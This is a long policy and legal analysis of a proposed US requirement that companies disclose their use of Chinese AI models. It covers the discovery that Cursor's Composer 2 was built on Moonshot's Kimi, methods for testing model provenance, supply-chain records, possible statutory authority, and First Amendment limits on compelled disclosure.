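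Anysphere's new coding model scored 61.3 on the company's own coding test, against 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). It cost $0.50 per million input tokens, a tenth of Opus's price. Someone who read only the announcement could easily have thought that a start-up had caught up with the leading American laboratories on its own.

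Less than a day after Cursor launched Composer 2, a developer known as Fynn was debugging requests to Cursor and noticed that the model's internal name included `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. The first part refers to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and "rl" to reinforcement learning, while "0317" is probably a date, two days before the launch. Moonshot employees then tested Composer 2's tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, and found it identical to Kimi's, according to BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* This is a strong clue but not proof, because a developer can reuse a model's tokeniser without using its weights.

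By 21 March Anysphere had confirmed the connection. Lee Robinson, a vice president, said about a quarter of the computing used for the finished model had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Anysphere's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged the announcement should have mentioned Kimi and promised to be clearer about the origin of future models. Moonshot said it had authorised the use through a commercial partnership arranged by Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

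Composer 2 therefore had a commercial paper trail, unlike the Qwen models that Airbnb downloaded for free, but Cursor's customers couldn't see it. Fynn's discovery depended on a name that Anysphere could have changed in minutes. Bot Mutiny notes that even the House committees, which had asked Anysphere for documents, cite the company's technical report and press coverage for the model's origin.

### Four possible definitions

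The AI researcher Nathan Lambert asked whether distillation, continued training or synthetic data using a Chinese model would make a new model Chinese under the disclosure plan. Continued training starts from the Chinese model's weights, while distillation uses only its answers. Synthetic data is text written by a model, and it may be a tiny part of the new model's training data.

A rule could define a Chinese model by where its developer is headquartered, whether its weights came from an earlier Chinese model, or whether its training data included Chinese models' outputs. It could instead cover only the use of services based in China, whatever the model's origin. The table applies each rule to five cases. It assumes that American companies did the training in the third and fourth cases, and that Composer 2 runs outside China.

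| Case | Developer's headquarters | Descent of the weights | Training on Chinese models' outputs | Use of a China-based service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Qwen on a US cloud | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Composer 2 | Not covered | Covered | Probably covered, through Kimi | Not covered |
| An American model's weights, further trained on DeepSeek's outputs | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
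| An American model trained from scratch, partly on text that Qwen wrote | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| An American vendor's product with an unmodified Chinese model inside | Covered only if the rule looks past the vendor | Covered, if the buyer can find out | Probably covered, if the buyer can find out | Covered only if the vendor sends requests to China |

Some entries read "probably" because developers often use their older models to write training material for new ones. Most recent Chinese models have therefore probably learned from the outputs of a Chinese model.

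A rule based on the developer's headquarters is the easiest to apply, since a company's address is usually public, but also the easiest to avoid. An American company could briefly fine-tune Qwen and rename it, and the result would count as an American model. A Chinese laboratory could publish its models through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The rule could also cover models that started out American. One example is the Llama model in which CrowdStrike found stronger biases than in DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek trained and published it, so a rule based on the developer's headquarters would treat it as Chinese, although its weights came from Meta. If an American company had done the same training, the model would count as American.

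Congress has considered a similar rule for government purchases. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar federal agencies from using AI models created by companies with ties to the Chinese Communist Party without special approval, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Ties to the party are a broader test than a company's address, and they are harder to establish. The bill's approach would fit DeepSeek's own models well, but it is less clear whether Moonshot would count as having "created" Composer 2.

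A rule that counted any model descended from Chinese weights would cover Composer 2 and Airbnb's customised Qwen, and companies couldn't avoid it by renaming a model. The main difficulty is deciding whether a model ever stops being Chinese. Thomson Reuters says it has "substantially retrained" its version of Qwen, and might reasonably ask how much retraining would be enough.

A limit based on computing could treat two models with the same Chinese base differently. In May Anysphere released Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) as Composer 2. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reported that Anysphere's own training accounted for 85% of the computing for Composer 2.5. A rule that exempted models whose Chinese base accounted for less than 20% of the computing would cover Composer 2, at about 25%, but exempt Composer 2.5, at 15%. If the two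 figures count computing in the same way, Anysphere got below 20% by doing nearly twice as much training of its own. Another company could do so with training that barely changed the model, and outsiders could not easily check its figures.

A simpler rule would require companies to disclose any model descended from Qwen or Kimi, however much they had changed it, and companies could describe the changes in the notice. The rule would still not cover models that were trained on a Chinese model's answers. CrowdStrike's results suggest that those models can pick up some of the problems that worry officials.

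Counting any model trained on a Chinese model's outputs would close that gap but cover far too many models. Much of the text that developers collect from the web now comes from AI models, usually without a label. An American laboratory could train on a million pages generated by Qwen without knowing it. A rule limited to deliberate use would be fairer, but it would depend on developers' records and honesty.

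The same reasoning would also make some Chinese models partly American. American agencies allege that Kimi K3 learned from text generated by Claude. If it did, and if learning from Qwen's text makes an American model Chinese, it is hard to explain why Kimi K3 would still be entirely Chinese.

The narrowest rule would cover only **use of a China-based service**, and it best fits the worry about customers' data. It would apply to an employee who pastes a contract into DeepSeek's chatbot, or a vendor whose software quietly sends requests to Moonshot's computers in China. It would miss companies that download Chinese models' weights and run them on American servers.

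Reuters did not report which definition officials had in mind, but its one example, Airbnb, helps narrow it down. A rule based on where the service is hosted would not cover Airbnb's Qwen models, which run in the US. A rule based on where the developer is headquartered would cover them only if officials still counted the original developer as the developer after Airbnb's changes. The most natural rule that includes Airbnb and leaves out most American models is one that covers any model whose weights derive from a Chinese model.

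It is also probably the best basis for a notice about a model's origin, because it has a factual answer that someone can test. Companies could disclose on a separate line whether any data goes to a company in China. Leaving the definition open would be worse than choosing an imperfect one, because companies would have to guess whether the rule covered them, and a court might reject a penalty because the rule was too vague.

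### Testing with the weights

A tester who has two models' weights can often tell whether one descends from the other. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that relies on the random numbers that fill a model when training from scratch begins. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small components that each respond to some pattern in the text, and chance determines which unit responds to which pattern. In two models trained from scratch, there is no reason for unit 5 in one to resemble unit 5 in the other. Fine-tuning changes the units gradually and usually leaves them in the same positions.

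The simple version of the test works in four steps:

1. Take the same layer from both models.
2. Pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other, choosing the pairs that make the units' weights as similar as possible overall.
3. Measure how often, and how closely, the paired units sit in the same positions.
4. Repeat for the other layers and combine the results.

The third step uses a standard measure called Spearman's rank correlation:

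r = 1 − 6Σd² / [h(h² − 1)]

Here h is the number of units in the layer, and d is the difference between a unit's position in one model and its partner's position in the other. Suppose a layer has only five units. If each one pairs with the unit in the same position, every d is zero and r is 1, which points to common descent. If units 1 to 5 pair with units 3, 5, 1, 2 and 4, the squared differences add up to 22 and r is −0.1, about what chance would produce. Real layers have thousands of units, so an r close to 1 is almost impossible by chance.

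The test turns r into a p-value, the probability of finding at least as close a match if the models were unrelated. Zhu and colleagues tried it on all 210 pairs among 21 public models with the same design. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with extremely small p-values. One of the related models, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Meta's Llama 2.

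This is encouraging for a rule based on descent, because a company could retrain Qwen heavily and still leave clear evidence of its origin. The researchers also checked for false alarms by training two models of the same design on the same data, starting from different random numbers, and the test did not identify them as related.

A company could hide a model's origin from the simple test by shuffling the model's hidden units and adjusting the connections to match. The shuffled model gives exactly the same answers, but its units no longer line up with the original's. The researchers therefore built a second test that pairs the two models' units twice, using two sets of internal signals that a company would have to shuffle in the same way to keep the model working. If the models are related, the two pairings agree even after shuffling.

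The second test also works on models of different designs. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B, and it still detected the connection when the researchers replaced individual layers and retrained them from scratch. Its results behaved much like p-values on 141 pairs of unrelated models, though they are not exact p-values. A determined company might still evade the test with a change that the researchers didn't try.

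Neither test would help enforce a rule about training on another model's outputs, because both count a distilled model as independent if its training started from its own random numbers, even when it learned everything from another model's answers.

Access is a bigger practical problem. Anyone can download Qwen or Kimi, but only Anysphere and its hosting companies are likely to have the weights of Composer 2. A regulator would need either legal authority to get them or an auditor whom Anysphere trusted to run the test on Anysphere's premises. The auditor would also have to check that the weights produced the same answers as the product customers were using, because a dishonest company could supply a different model.

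### Testing from the answers alone

Outsiders usually have only a model's answers. In Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, the tester sends the same short, unpredictable prompts to a suspect model and its possible parent, and counts how often both continue with the same token. The similarity score is:

μ = number of prompts with the same next token / total number of prompts

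A score of 42% means little by itself, since unrelated models also agree quite often. The tester therefore compares the suspect with a set of unrelated control models. Suppose that over 1,000 prompts the suspect agrees with Qwen 42% of the time and with the most similar control model 30% of the time. A standard formula shows whether chance could explain the gap:

z = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √[2p(1 − p) / T]

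In this formula, μ₁ and μ₂ are the two scores, p is their average and T is the number of prompts. With ten control models, the strictest threshold for an overall false-alarm risk of 5% is about 2.6. Here z is about 5.6, so the tester would conclude that the suspect resembles Qwen more than chance can explain. The tester calls the suspect a descendant only if it scores higher than every control model.

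Nikolić and colleagues tried a test for whether one model descends from another on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the models the test flagged were descendants, and it found 80% to 90% of all descendants. When the tester already suspected a particular parent, almost every positive result was correct. Choosing prompts more carefully cut the number needed to about 500.

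The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of control models. With only four random controls on the more varied of the study's two collections, fewer than 10% of the flagged models were real descendants. Coding models may agree with each other simply because they do the same job, so using only general chatbots as controls can make unrelated coding models look related. Using more prompts did not solve this, because the test found more descendants but also picked up more weak resemblances between unrelated models. The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is at least 500 times that size.

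A newer method looks for shared mistakes, much as a teacher might suspect copying when two pupils give the same strange wrong answer. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) selects multiple-choice questions that the original model answers wrongly, confidently and consistently, and that unrelated models rarely get wrong in the same way. It then tests the suspected copy on these questions with the options in different orders. On 40 such questions, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same wrong answer as the original on 39. Another Alibaba model, Qwen3-1.7B, matched the original on only 10, the number expected from guessing among four options.

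Across 770 pairs of models, the method found 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. It found 93.5% of the related pairs in a second test that varied how the models were deployed, for example by changing their instructions.

These are good results for research, but a regulator would need to use them carefully. Suppose it tested 1,000 products for descent from one Qwen model, and 100 of them did descend from it. At the 87.8% rate, the regulator would find about 88 of those and wrongly accuse 9 others. If only 10 products descended from the model, it would find about 9 and wrongly accuse 10, so more than half of the accusations would be false.

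Testing a product for many Chinese models would raise the chance of a false match. The result for Qwen3-1.7B shows that the test identifies descent from a particular base model, not which company made it, so a regulator would need a separate set of questions for each base model. DoorDash alone had deployed 25 Chinese model families. If a regulator tested an unrelated product against 25 base models, with an independent 1% chance of a false match each time, the product would have a 22% chance of matching at least one. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches but miss more real descendants. A positive result would therefore justify asking a company for its records, but not fining it straight away.

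Companies can also defeat the tests, deliberately or by accident. Nikolić et al. and Zhang et al. both assume that the company isn't trying to evade the tests. A company that was trying could detect the test questions or alter its model's answers. An honest company's travel assistant might refuse to answer quiz questions, and it would then seem unrelated to every model, because *Stemma* counts an unusable answer as a mismatch. The tests also work only on models that outsiders can question, which rules out purely internal tools.

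A Chinese developer might have better evidence of a model's origin than an American regulator. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that use the order in which a developer fed text to its model during training. They can show, with exact p-values, whether another model or a piece of text came from that model. But the tests are expensive to run, and the developer must reveal at least part of that order, such as the sequence of the Wikipedia articles in the training data. An American regulator would need Alibaba's help to find hidden copies of Qwen this way.

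### Records that follow the model

Because testing can't find every Chinese model, a disclosure rule would depend mainly on companies keeping records and passing them on. The House chairmen recommend a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials. The bill of materials would help buyers identify the models behind a product and trace their origins, according to IANS. Some software makers already give customers similar lists of components so they can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them.

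The standard would specify what a record must contain and define its terms, including whether "origin" refers to the original developer or the last company to change the model. The bill of materials would use those terms to describe a particular product. Without a common standard, Anysphere might list its model as "Composer 2, developed in San Francisco" and another vendor might list a similar one as "Kimi K2.5, modified", and both could call their records accurate.

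Take a bank whose programmers use Cursor. To write an accurate notice, the bank would need Anysphere to tell it:

- the name, exact version and developer of the original model
- which companies changed the weights afterwards, and how
- which other models' outputs those companies deliberately used in training
- where the model runs, and who receives the bank's data
- when Anysphere plans to replace the model.

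The last item matters because vendors change models often. Anysphere released Composer 2.5 two months after Composer 2. Both were based on Kimi, but the next version might not be, so a notice the bank wrote in March could be wrong by summer. Some products also send different requests to different models, so the record would have to list every model.

Anysphere would need similar information from its own suppliers. If it got Kimi through Fireworks, it would need to know which file Fireworks supplied and whether Fireworks had changed it. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can help. Identical copies of a model have the same hash, so a buyer can check that a supplier has delivered the file it promised. But even slight fine-tuning changes the hash completely, so each company that alters the model would have to record the hashes of the file it received and the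 file it passed on. If one company doesn't, later buyers can't use hashes to trace the model back to its source.

Some information may not exist. A developer can list the DeepSeek answers it bought or generated, but it probably can't list every web page that a Chinese model wrote. Requiring that list would encourage false statements. Companies would want a minimum size to exclude small experiments, as DoorDash did when it counted only uses costing at least $5,000. A cost cut-off would suit a large company's internal inventory better than a vendor's product, because a cheap model inside a popular product may handle many customers' data.

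Records and tests would work better together. If a vendor states that its model descends from Llama, an auditor can test that one claim, and tests are most accurate when the parent is named. A vendor's claim to have trained its model from scratch is harder to check, because the auditor would have to compare the model with every plausible Chinese base, and finding no match would not prove the claim. Records of the original training, such as computing bills and saved early versions of the weights, would then be better evidence than any test of the model's answers.

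## Whether the government has the power to require disclosure

Companies will have to follow standards for recording where models come from only if a law requires it. The full Reuters story, which AsiaOne ran, doesn't mention a legal basis for the disclosure plan. The administration could try to use one of several existing laws or ask Congress for a new one.

OSTP, one of the two bodies that discussed the plan, could not itself require disclosure. Congress created it in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology, and gave it no general power to regulate businesses. The president could sign an executive order, but it could bind private companies only if it drew on a power that Congress had already granted. The Treasury has many such powers, mostly over taxes, banks and sanctions.

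The plan therefore needs a law that applies to ordinary companies such as Airbnb and also lets an agency require them to disclose information to the public. Most of the available laws meet only one of these conditions. Judges also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes after the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024, so relying on a creative reading is riskier than before.

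### The Treasury's emergency powers

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president may then investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. A separate clause lets the president require anyone to keep records of those dealings and to "furnish under oath" complete information about them.

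The Treasury already uses IEEPA to collect information about Chinese AI. Since January 2025 it has required Americans to notify it of certain investments in Chinese AI companies. It could write a similar rule for Chinese models, requiring companies to report each model's name, version and purpose on a form. But investors send their notifications to the Treasury, which generally keeps them confidential. In the IEEPA clause, "furnish" information most naturally means give it to the government, and there is no mention of telling customers.

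Officials might instead rely on the power to regulate the use of foreign property, and let a company use Qwen only if it posted a notice. For that to work, Alibaba would need an interest in the copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers. The Treasury defines "interest" very broadly, and a developer normally keeps the copyright in a model it lets others use for free. A company could still argue that a permanent free licence leaves little foreign interest to regulate, especially if it has retrained the model heavily.

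IEEPA also does not allow the president to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import of information or informational materials in any format. The act's examples include publications, films and CD-ROMs. Published weights are a file that anyone can download, so a company could argue that they are information too. The government would probably reply that weights perform a function, as software does, unlike a book or a film. No court appears to have decided whether this exemption covers AI models.

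In 2020 two federal judges relied on the exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, which would have cut off the videos that users shared. A company would find it harder to win a case over model weights. But a public notice meant to discourage people from using Qwen would look more like indirect regulation of an import than a confidential form counting Qwen's users would.

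In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. It rejected the government's argument that a power to "regulate" imports included a power to tax them. The decision doesn't affect reporting duties, because the act expressly allows the government to require reports. But it weakens any argument that the power to "regulate" includes a power to require public notices, since the act's list of powers mentions neither notices nor tariffs.

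The government could fairly answer that a tariff raises revenue, which the Constitution leaves to Congress, while a condition on the use of a foreign product is an ordinary kind of regulation. Three of the six justices in the majority in the tariff case also reasoned that Congress must speak clearly before a president can claim a power of vast economic importance. That reasoning would probably count for less here, because requiring a disclosure on a website has a much smaller economic effect than tariffs on most of the world's goods.

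### The Commerce Department's supply chain rules

The most relevant power belongs to the Commerce Department. Under a 2019 executive order, it may review transactions in information technology from companies subject to the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China. The rules cover using software as well as buying it. If the department finds an "undue or unacceptable" risk, it can ban the transaction or set conditions on it.

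Commerce used these rules in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. In January 2025 it adopted a ban on certain Chinese and Russian software and hardware in connected cars, and required carmakers and importers to file declarations with the department that they comply. Carmakers don't have to publish these declarations.

The department could try to make a public notice a condition of using Qwen. It would first have to find a serious risk, and there is little published evidence of one when a company runs a customer service assistant on American servers. Even if the department found that Qwen posed an unacceptable risk to national security, a judge might ask how a notice on Airbnb's website would reduce that risk.

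The 2019 order was issued under IEEPA, so the exemption for informational materials applies here too. The draft rules on Chinese open models that Commerce officials circulated and then shelved would have faced the same objection.

### Investors and consumers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already requires listed companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, to disclose a great deal about themselves. Its general rules mostly concern material facts. Under a 1976 Supreme Court test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important.

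Most use of Chinese models is probably immaterial by that test. If a company with $10 billion in annual revenue could replace its Chinese model for $5 million, few shareholders would need to know. The use could be material for a coding company whose only product was derived from Kimi, because a ban might leave it with nothing to sell. That company would describe the danger as a business risk in its annual report, but it could choose its own wording.

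Companies don't always have to disclose even material facts. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that shareholders can't sue under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule over pure silence. They can sue over half-truths, so a company that boasted to investors of its "American AI" while running Qwen would risk a lawsuit. The SEC could write a specific rule on Chinese models, but it would have to show that the rule protects investors or serves the public interest. Such a rule would mostly not cover start-ups with no listed shares.

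The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reaches far more companies, because it can act against unfair or deceptive practices across most of the economy. Its 1983 policy on deception covers statements and omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Airbnb has said publicly that its Chinese models run only through American providers. If that were false and customers relied on it, the FTC would have an ordinary deception case.

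It is harder for the FTC to act against a company that says nothing about where its model came from. A customer who opens a support chat probably has no belief about which company trained the model, so the company's silence doesn't mislead them. Anysphere came closer to deception when it launched Composer 2, because it described its own training but didn't mention that it had started from a Kimi base model. Business customers could plausibly have taken that to mean the model was Anysphere's own work.

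The FTC would have to write a rule to impose a general duty to post notices, and Congress made the procedure for such rules slow. The agency must show that a deceptive or unfair practice is widespread and give companies a chance to dispute the evidence at a hearing. It also has a separate power to order companies to answer detailed questions, which it could use to conduct a confidential survey sooner than it could require public notices.

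Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, any agency that wants the same information from ten or more companies normally also needs approval from the White House budget office, even if the companies would disclose it to the public rather than to the agency.

### Federal contracts and a new law

The government has more freedom to require disclosure from companies that want to sell to it. Section 889 of a 2018 law bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei and ZTE equipment, even in work unrelated to the contract. Bidders must state whether they use it, and a contractor that later discovers such equipment must normally report it within one business day. Officials could similarly ask every bidder to name the Chinese models it uses.

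But Congress passed Section 889. Without a similar law, the president would have to rely on a general power to keep federal purchasing economical and efficient. Several appeals courts read that power narrowly when they refused to let the Biden administration require contractors' staff to have COVID-19 vaccinations. Requiring contractors to tell the contracting officer which models a product contains would be fairly safe legally, because it concerns what the government is buying. Requiring them to post a notice on their public websites would be riskier, because it has much less to do with the purchase.

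Requiring disclosure through contract terms might also violate the First Amendment. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the government can't use funding conditions to make organisations adopt its views outside the programme it is paying for. Such terms also wouldn't apply to companies that sell nothing to the government, including many start-ups.

A new act of Congress would be the most secure legal basis for requiring disclosure. Congress could define what counts as a Chinese model, decide which companies and uses to cover, require a public notice and set penalties. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes a related bipartisan House bill that would direct the FTC to set transparency requirements for the data behind high-impact AI models. Unlike the disclosure plan, that bill concerns the companies that develop models rather than those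 that use them.

A statute would settle which agency had the authority, but companies could still challenge the notice as compelled speech.

### How courts judge compelled disclosure

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak. Businesses have this right too, though courts give commercial speech, such as advertising, less protection than political speech. Congressional Digest's *Regulating Commercial Speech* (2026) describes required disclosures as occupying "an uneasy and shifting space" in the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, set out three standards that a judge might apply:

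- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when the government dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.
- **Intermediate scrutiny**, from the 1980 case *Central Hudson*, applies to commercial speech. The government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without being more extensive than necessary.
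- ***Zauderer* review**, from a 1985 case, is the most lenient. The required statement must be purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws that reach this standard survive.

Philip Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The advertisement didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, which many people would confuse with fees. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require lawyers to mention the costs. It reasoned that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about the terms of a service.

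*Zauderer* concerned an advertisement that could mislead people. Airbnb's support assistant makes no claim about where its model came from, so a notice about Qwen would not correct a false impression. Whether *Zauderer* applies to such a notice depends on how far courts extend it beyond preventing deception.

### Meat labels and conflict minerals

In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), the full federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, extended *Zauderer* to cover government interests besides preventing deception. The Agriculture Department had required labels on cuts of meat to state where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Meat companies objected that this only satisfied curiosity. The court upheld the labels, citing the long history of origin labels, consumers' wish to know where their food comes from, and the labels' usefulness if contaminated meat reached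 the shops.

One of the judges, Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, went further. He wrote separately that the labels were lawful because the government has traditionally supported American farmers and manufacturers against foreign competitors. His reasoning could help the administration, because under it officials could admit that they hoped a notice would steer buyers towards American models.

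The courts upheld the labels, but Congress removed beef and pork from the requirement in 2015, after the World Trade Organization had ruled for Canada and Mexico and cleared the way for them to retaliate.

The same appeals court reached the opposite result over conflict minerals. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to make companies investigate whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, where mineral sales were funding armed groups. The SEC's rule required some companies to state, in a report and on their websites, that a product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

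In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a three-judge panel struck down that statement in 2014. It reconsidered the case after the meat ruling and struck the statement down again in 2015, by two votes to one. The majority confined *Zauderer* to advertising and labels at the point of sale, found no proof that the statement would weaken the armed groups, and thought the words accused companies of moral guilt for a distant war. The panel left in place the duties to investigate and to file a report.

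The SEC had argued that "conflict free" was factual because the law defined it. The majority replied that a government could then turn any slogan into a fact by defining it, and make companies confess that their products were not "fair trade". The same objection would apply to a notice that said "Chinese AI". A statute could define the term, but if the definition covered a model that an American company had almost completely retrained, the company could reasonably object to calling that model Chinese.

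Both cases involved foreign origin, and both sets of companies could have complied in a few words. Shoppers could draw their own conclusions from the meat label, which named a country, but the minerals statement came close to giving them a conclusion. For a notice about Qwen, that difference matters more than the type of product in each case.

### NIFLA and the dispute over "uncontroversial"

The Supreme Court made disclosure laws harder to defend in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court voted five to four not to apply *Zauderer*, because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The majority said it was not questioning the legality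 of purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

Lower courts disagree about how controversial a required disclosure can be. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, upheld a notice about radiation from mobile phones because it did not make shops take sides in a heated political argument. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that later panels rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. In 2024 the same court blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation. A federal judge in New York has since upheld a law requiring such companies to disclose their moderation policies, according to Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law*.

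Where a company sues could therefore matter as much as what the notice contains. Airbnb and DoorDash are based in San Francisco, which is in the Ninth Circuit. A trade association could probably also sue in Washington, D.C., where the meat and minerals rulings are both precedents.

The Supreme Court may take up the question. In June 2026 it asked the administration for its view of *PhRMA v. O'Day*, a challenge to an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on their prices. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the business-friendly Washington Legal Foundation, describes the case as one about the constitutional limits of mandatory disclosure. The request is awkward for the administration, because lawyers challenging a notice about Chinese models would quote anything it wrote in favour of drug companies' right not to disclose.

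### The challenge to California's training data law

The closest current case is a lawsuit over a California AI disclosure law. Since January 2026, the law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train AI systems available to Californians. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the data and whether the developer used synthetic data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which also owns Anysphere, so a company with an obvious interest in the disclosure plan is already challenging a similar requirement in court.

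On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. He was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used the *Zauderer* test outside cases about misleading advertisements. Even under *Central Hudson*, he found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information.

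California's win was provisional, and Bernal also found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that the law demanded more than necessary. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remained in force.

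California argues that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, also filed a brief in the case. Its page on that brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), adds that large AI companies otherwise control what the public can learn about their systems. Both arguments would support a neutral notice about a model's origin. If the Ninth Circuit accepts them, a federal rule would be easier to defend in California.

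AB 2013 may already apply to some Chinese models. Popular AI notes that the law covers organisations that substantially modify an AI system for public use, including by fine-tuning it. Airbnb's customised Qwen assistant might fit that description. xAI complained that the law was unclear about systems adapted from someone else's, but Bernal declined to decide the question because xAI had not shown that it had any such systems. Airbnb and Anysphere have them, and could raise the question if California tried to enforce the law against them.

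### A neutral notice and a warning

Officials could write a neutral notice, such as "This service uses Qwen, developed by Alibaba." They could also write a warning, such as "Warning: This service uses Chinese AI, which may endanger your data and national security." The table applies the usual tests to each.

| Test | Neutral notice | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Purely factual | Yes, if the service uses Qwen. A retrained model might need "based on Qwen" | Doubtful. "Chinese AI" needs a definition, and "may endanger" is a prediction |
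| Uncontroversial | Probably. It names a product and its maker | Probably not. Companies and experts dispute the danger on American servers |
| Burden | Small for one known model, larger if the company must question its suppliers | Larger, because the company must argue against its own service |
| Likely standard | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* | *Central Hudson* or strict scrutiny |
| Likely result | Would probably survive | Would probably fail |

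The neutral notice resembles one that New York requires when a shop uses customers' personal data to set individual prices. A federal judge upheld that requirement in 2025, reasoning that the notice was "necessarily accurate" because shops had to post it only when they set prices this way (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). A company would likewise have to name Qwen only if it used Qwen. The law on pricing notices is still changing, however. Devlin (2026) describes a newer decision from the federal court in Manhattan as a sign that such laws face a First Amendment test.

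Another recent ruling slightly strengthens the legal case for the neutral notice. In August 2026 a federal appeals court struck down a New York City law that made DoorDash and its rivals give restaurants their customers' names and contact details. The court objected that the law made the companies disclose information about their customers, not just about their own services, according to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional, US appeals court* (2026). The name of the model behind an assistant is information about the company's own service.

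A company could also challenge the neutral notice by arguing that competition with China is so heated that even Alibaba's name is controversial. Courts would probably resist this argument, because accepting it could make almost any origin label unlawful whenever relations with the country were bad. The notice is easier to challenge when customers never interact with the model. A line beside Airbnb's chat window tells guests about the service they are using, but a notice about software that summarises support calls or sorts DoorDash's inventory has less to do with anything customers are buying. Judges who confine *Zauderer* to labels and advertisements might apply a stricter test to this second kind of notice.

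The warning resembles a notice that a federal court has blocked. Texas passed a law requiring foods that contain any of 44 ingredients to carry a label warning that authorities in Australia, Canada, the European Union or the United Kingdom did not recommend an ingredient for human consumption. In its *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas found the label too controversial for *Zauderer* to apply. The court accepted that Texas had a substantial interest in public health, but held that the label would fail even the *Central Hudson* test, because the state could have run its own advertising campaign and had not shown that one would be ineffective.

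The federal government would face the same objection. The NSA, the FBI and CISA have already published an advisory about Chinese AI developers, so officials can inform the public themselves. They could reply that American companies kept using the models after the advisory. But it was mostly about copying and included no advice for customers, such as Airbnb's guests. A court might expect the government to try a campaign aimed at customers before requiring companies to inform them.

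An official warning could be easier to defend in court if it described a measured risk in a particular product. If the government had tested a version of Qwen and found that strangers could easily hijack agents built on it, a short statement of that result would be closer to a safety label. But the statement would go out of date with the next version, and it would be misleading on a service that didn't let the model take actions.

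### An openly stated aim of shaming

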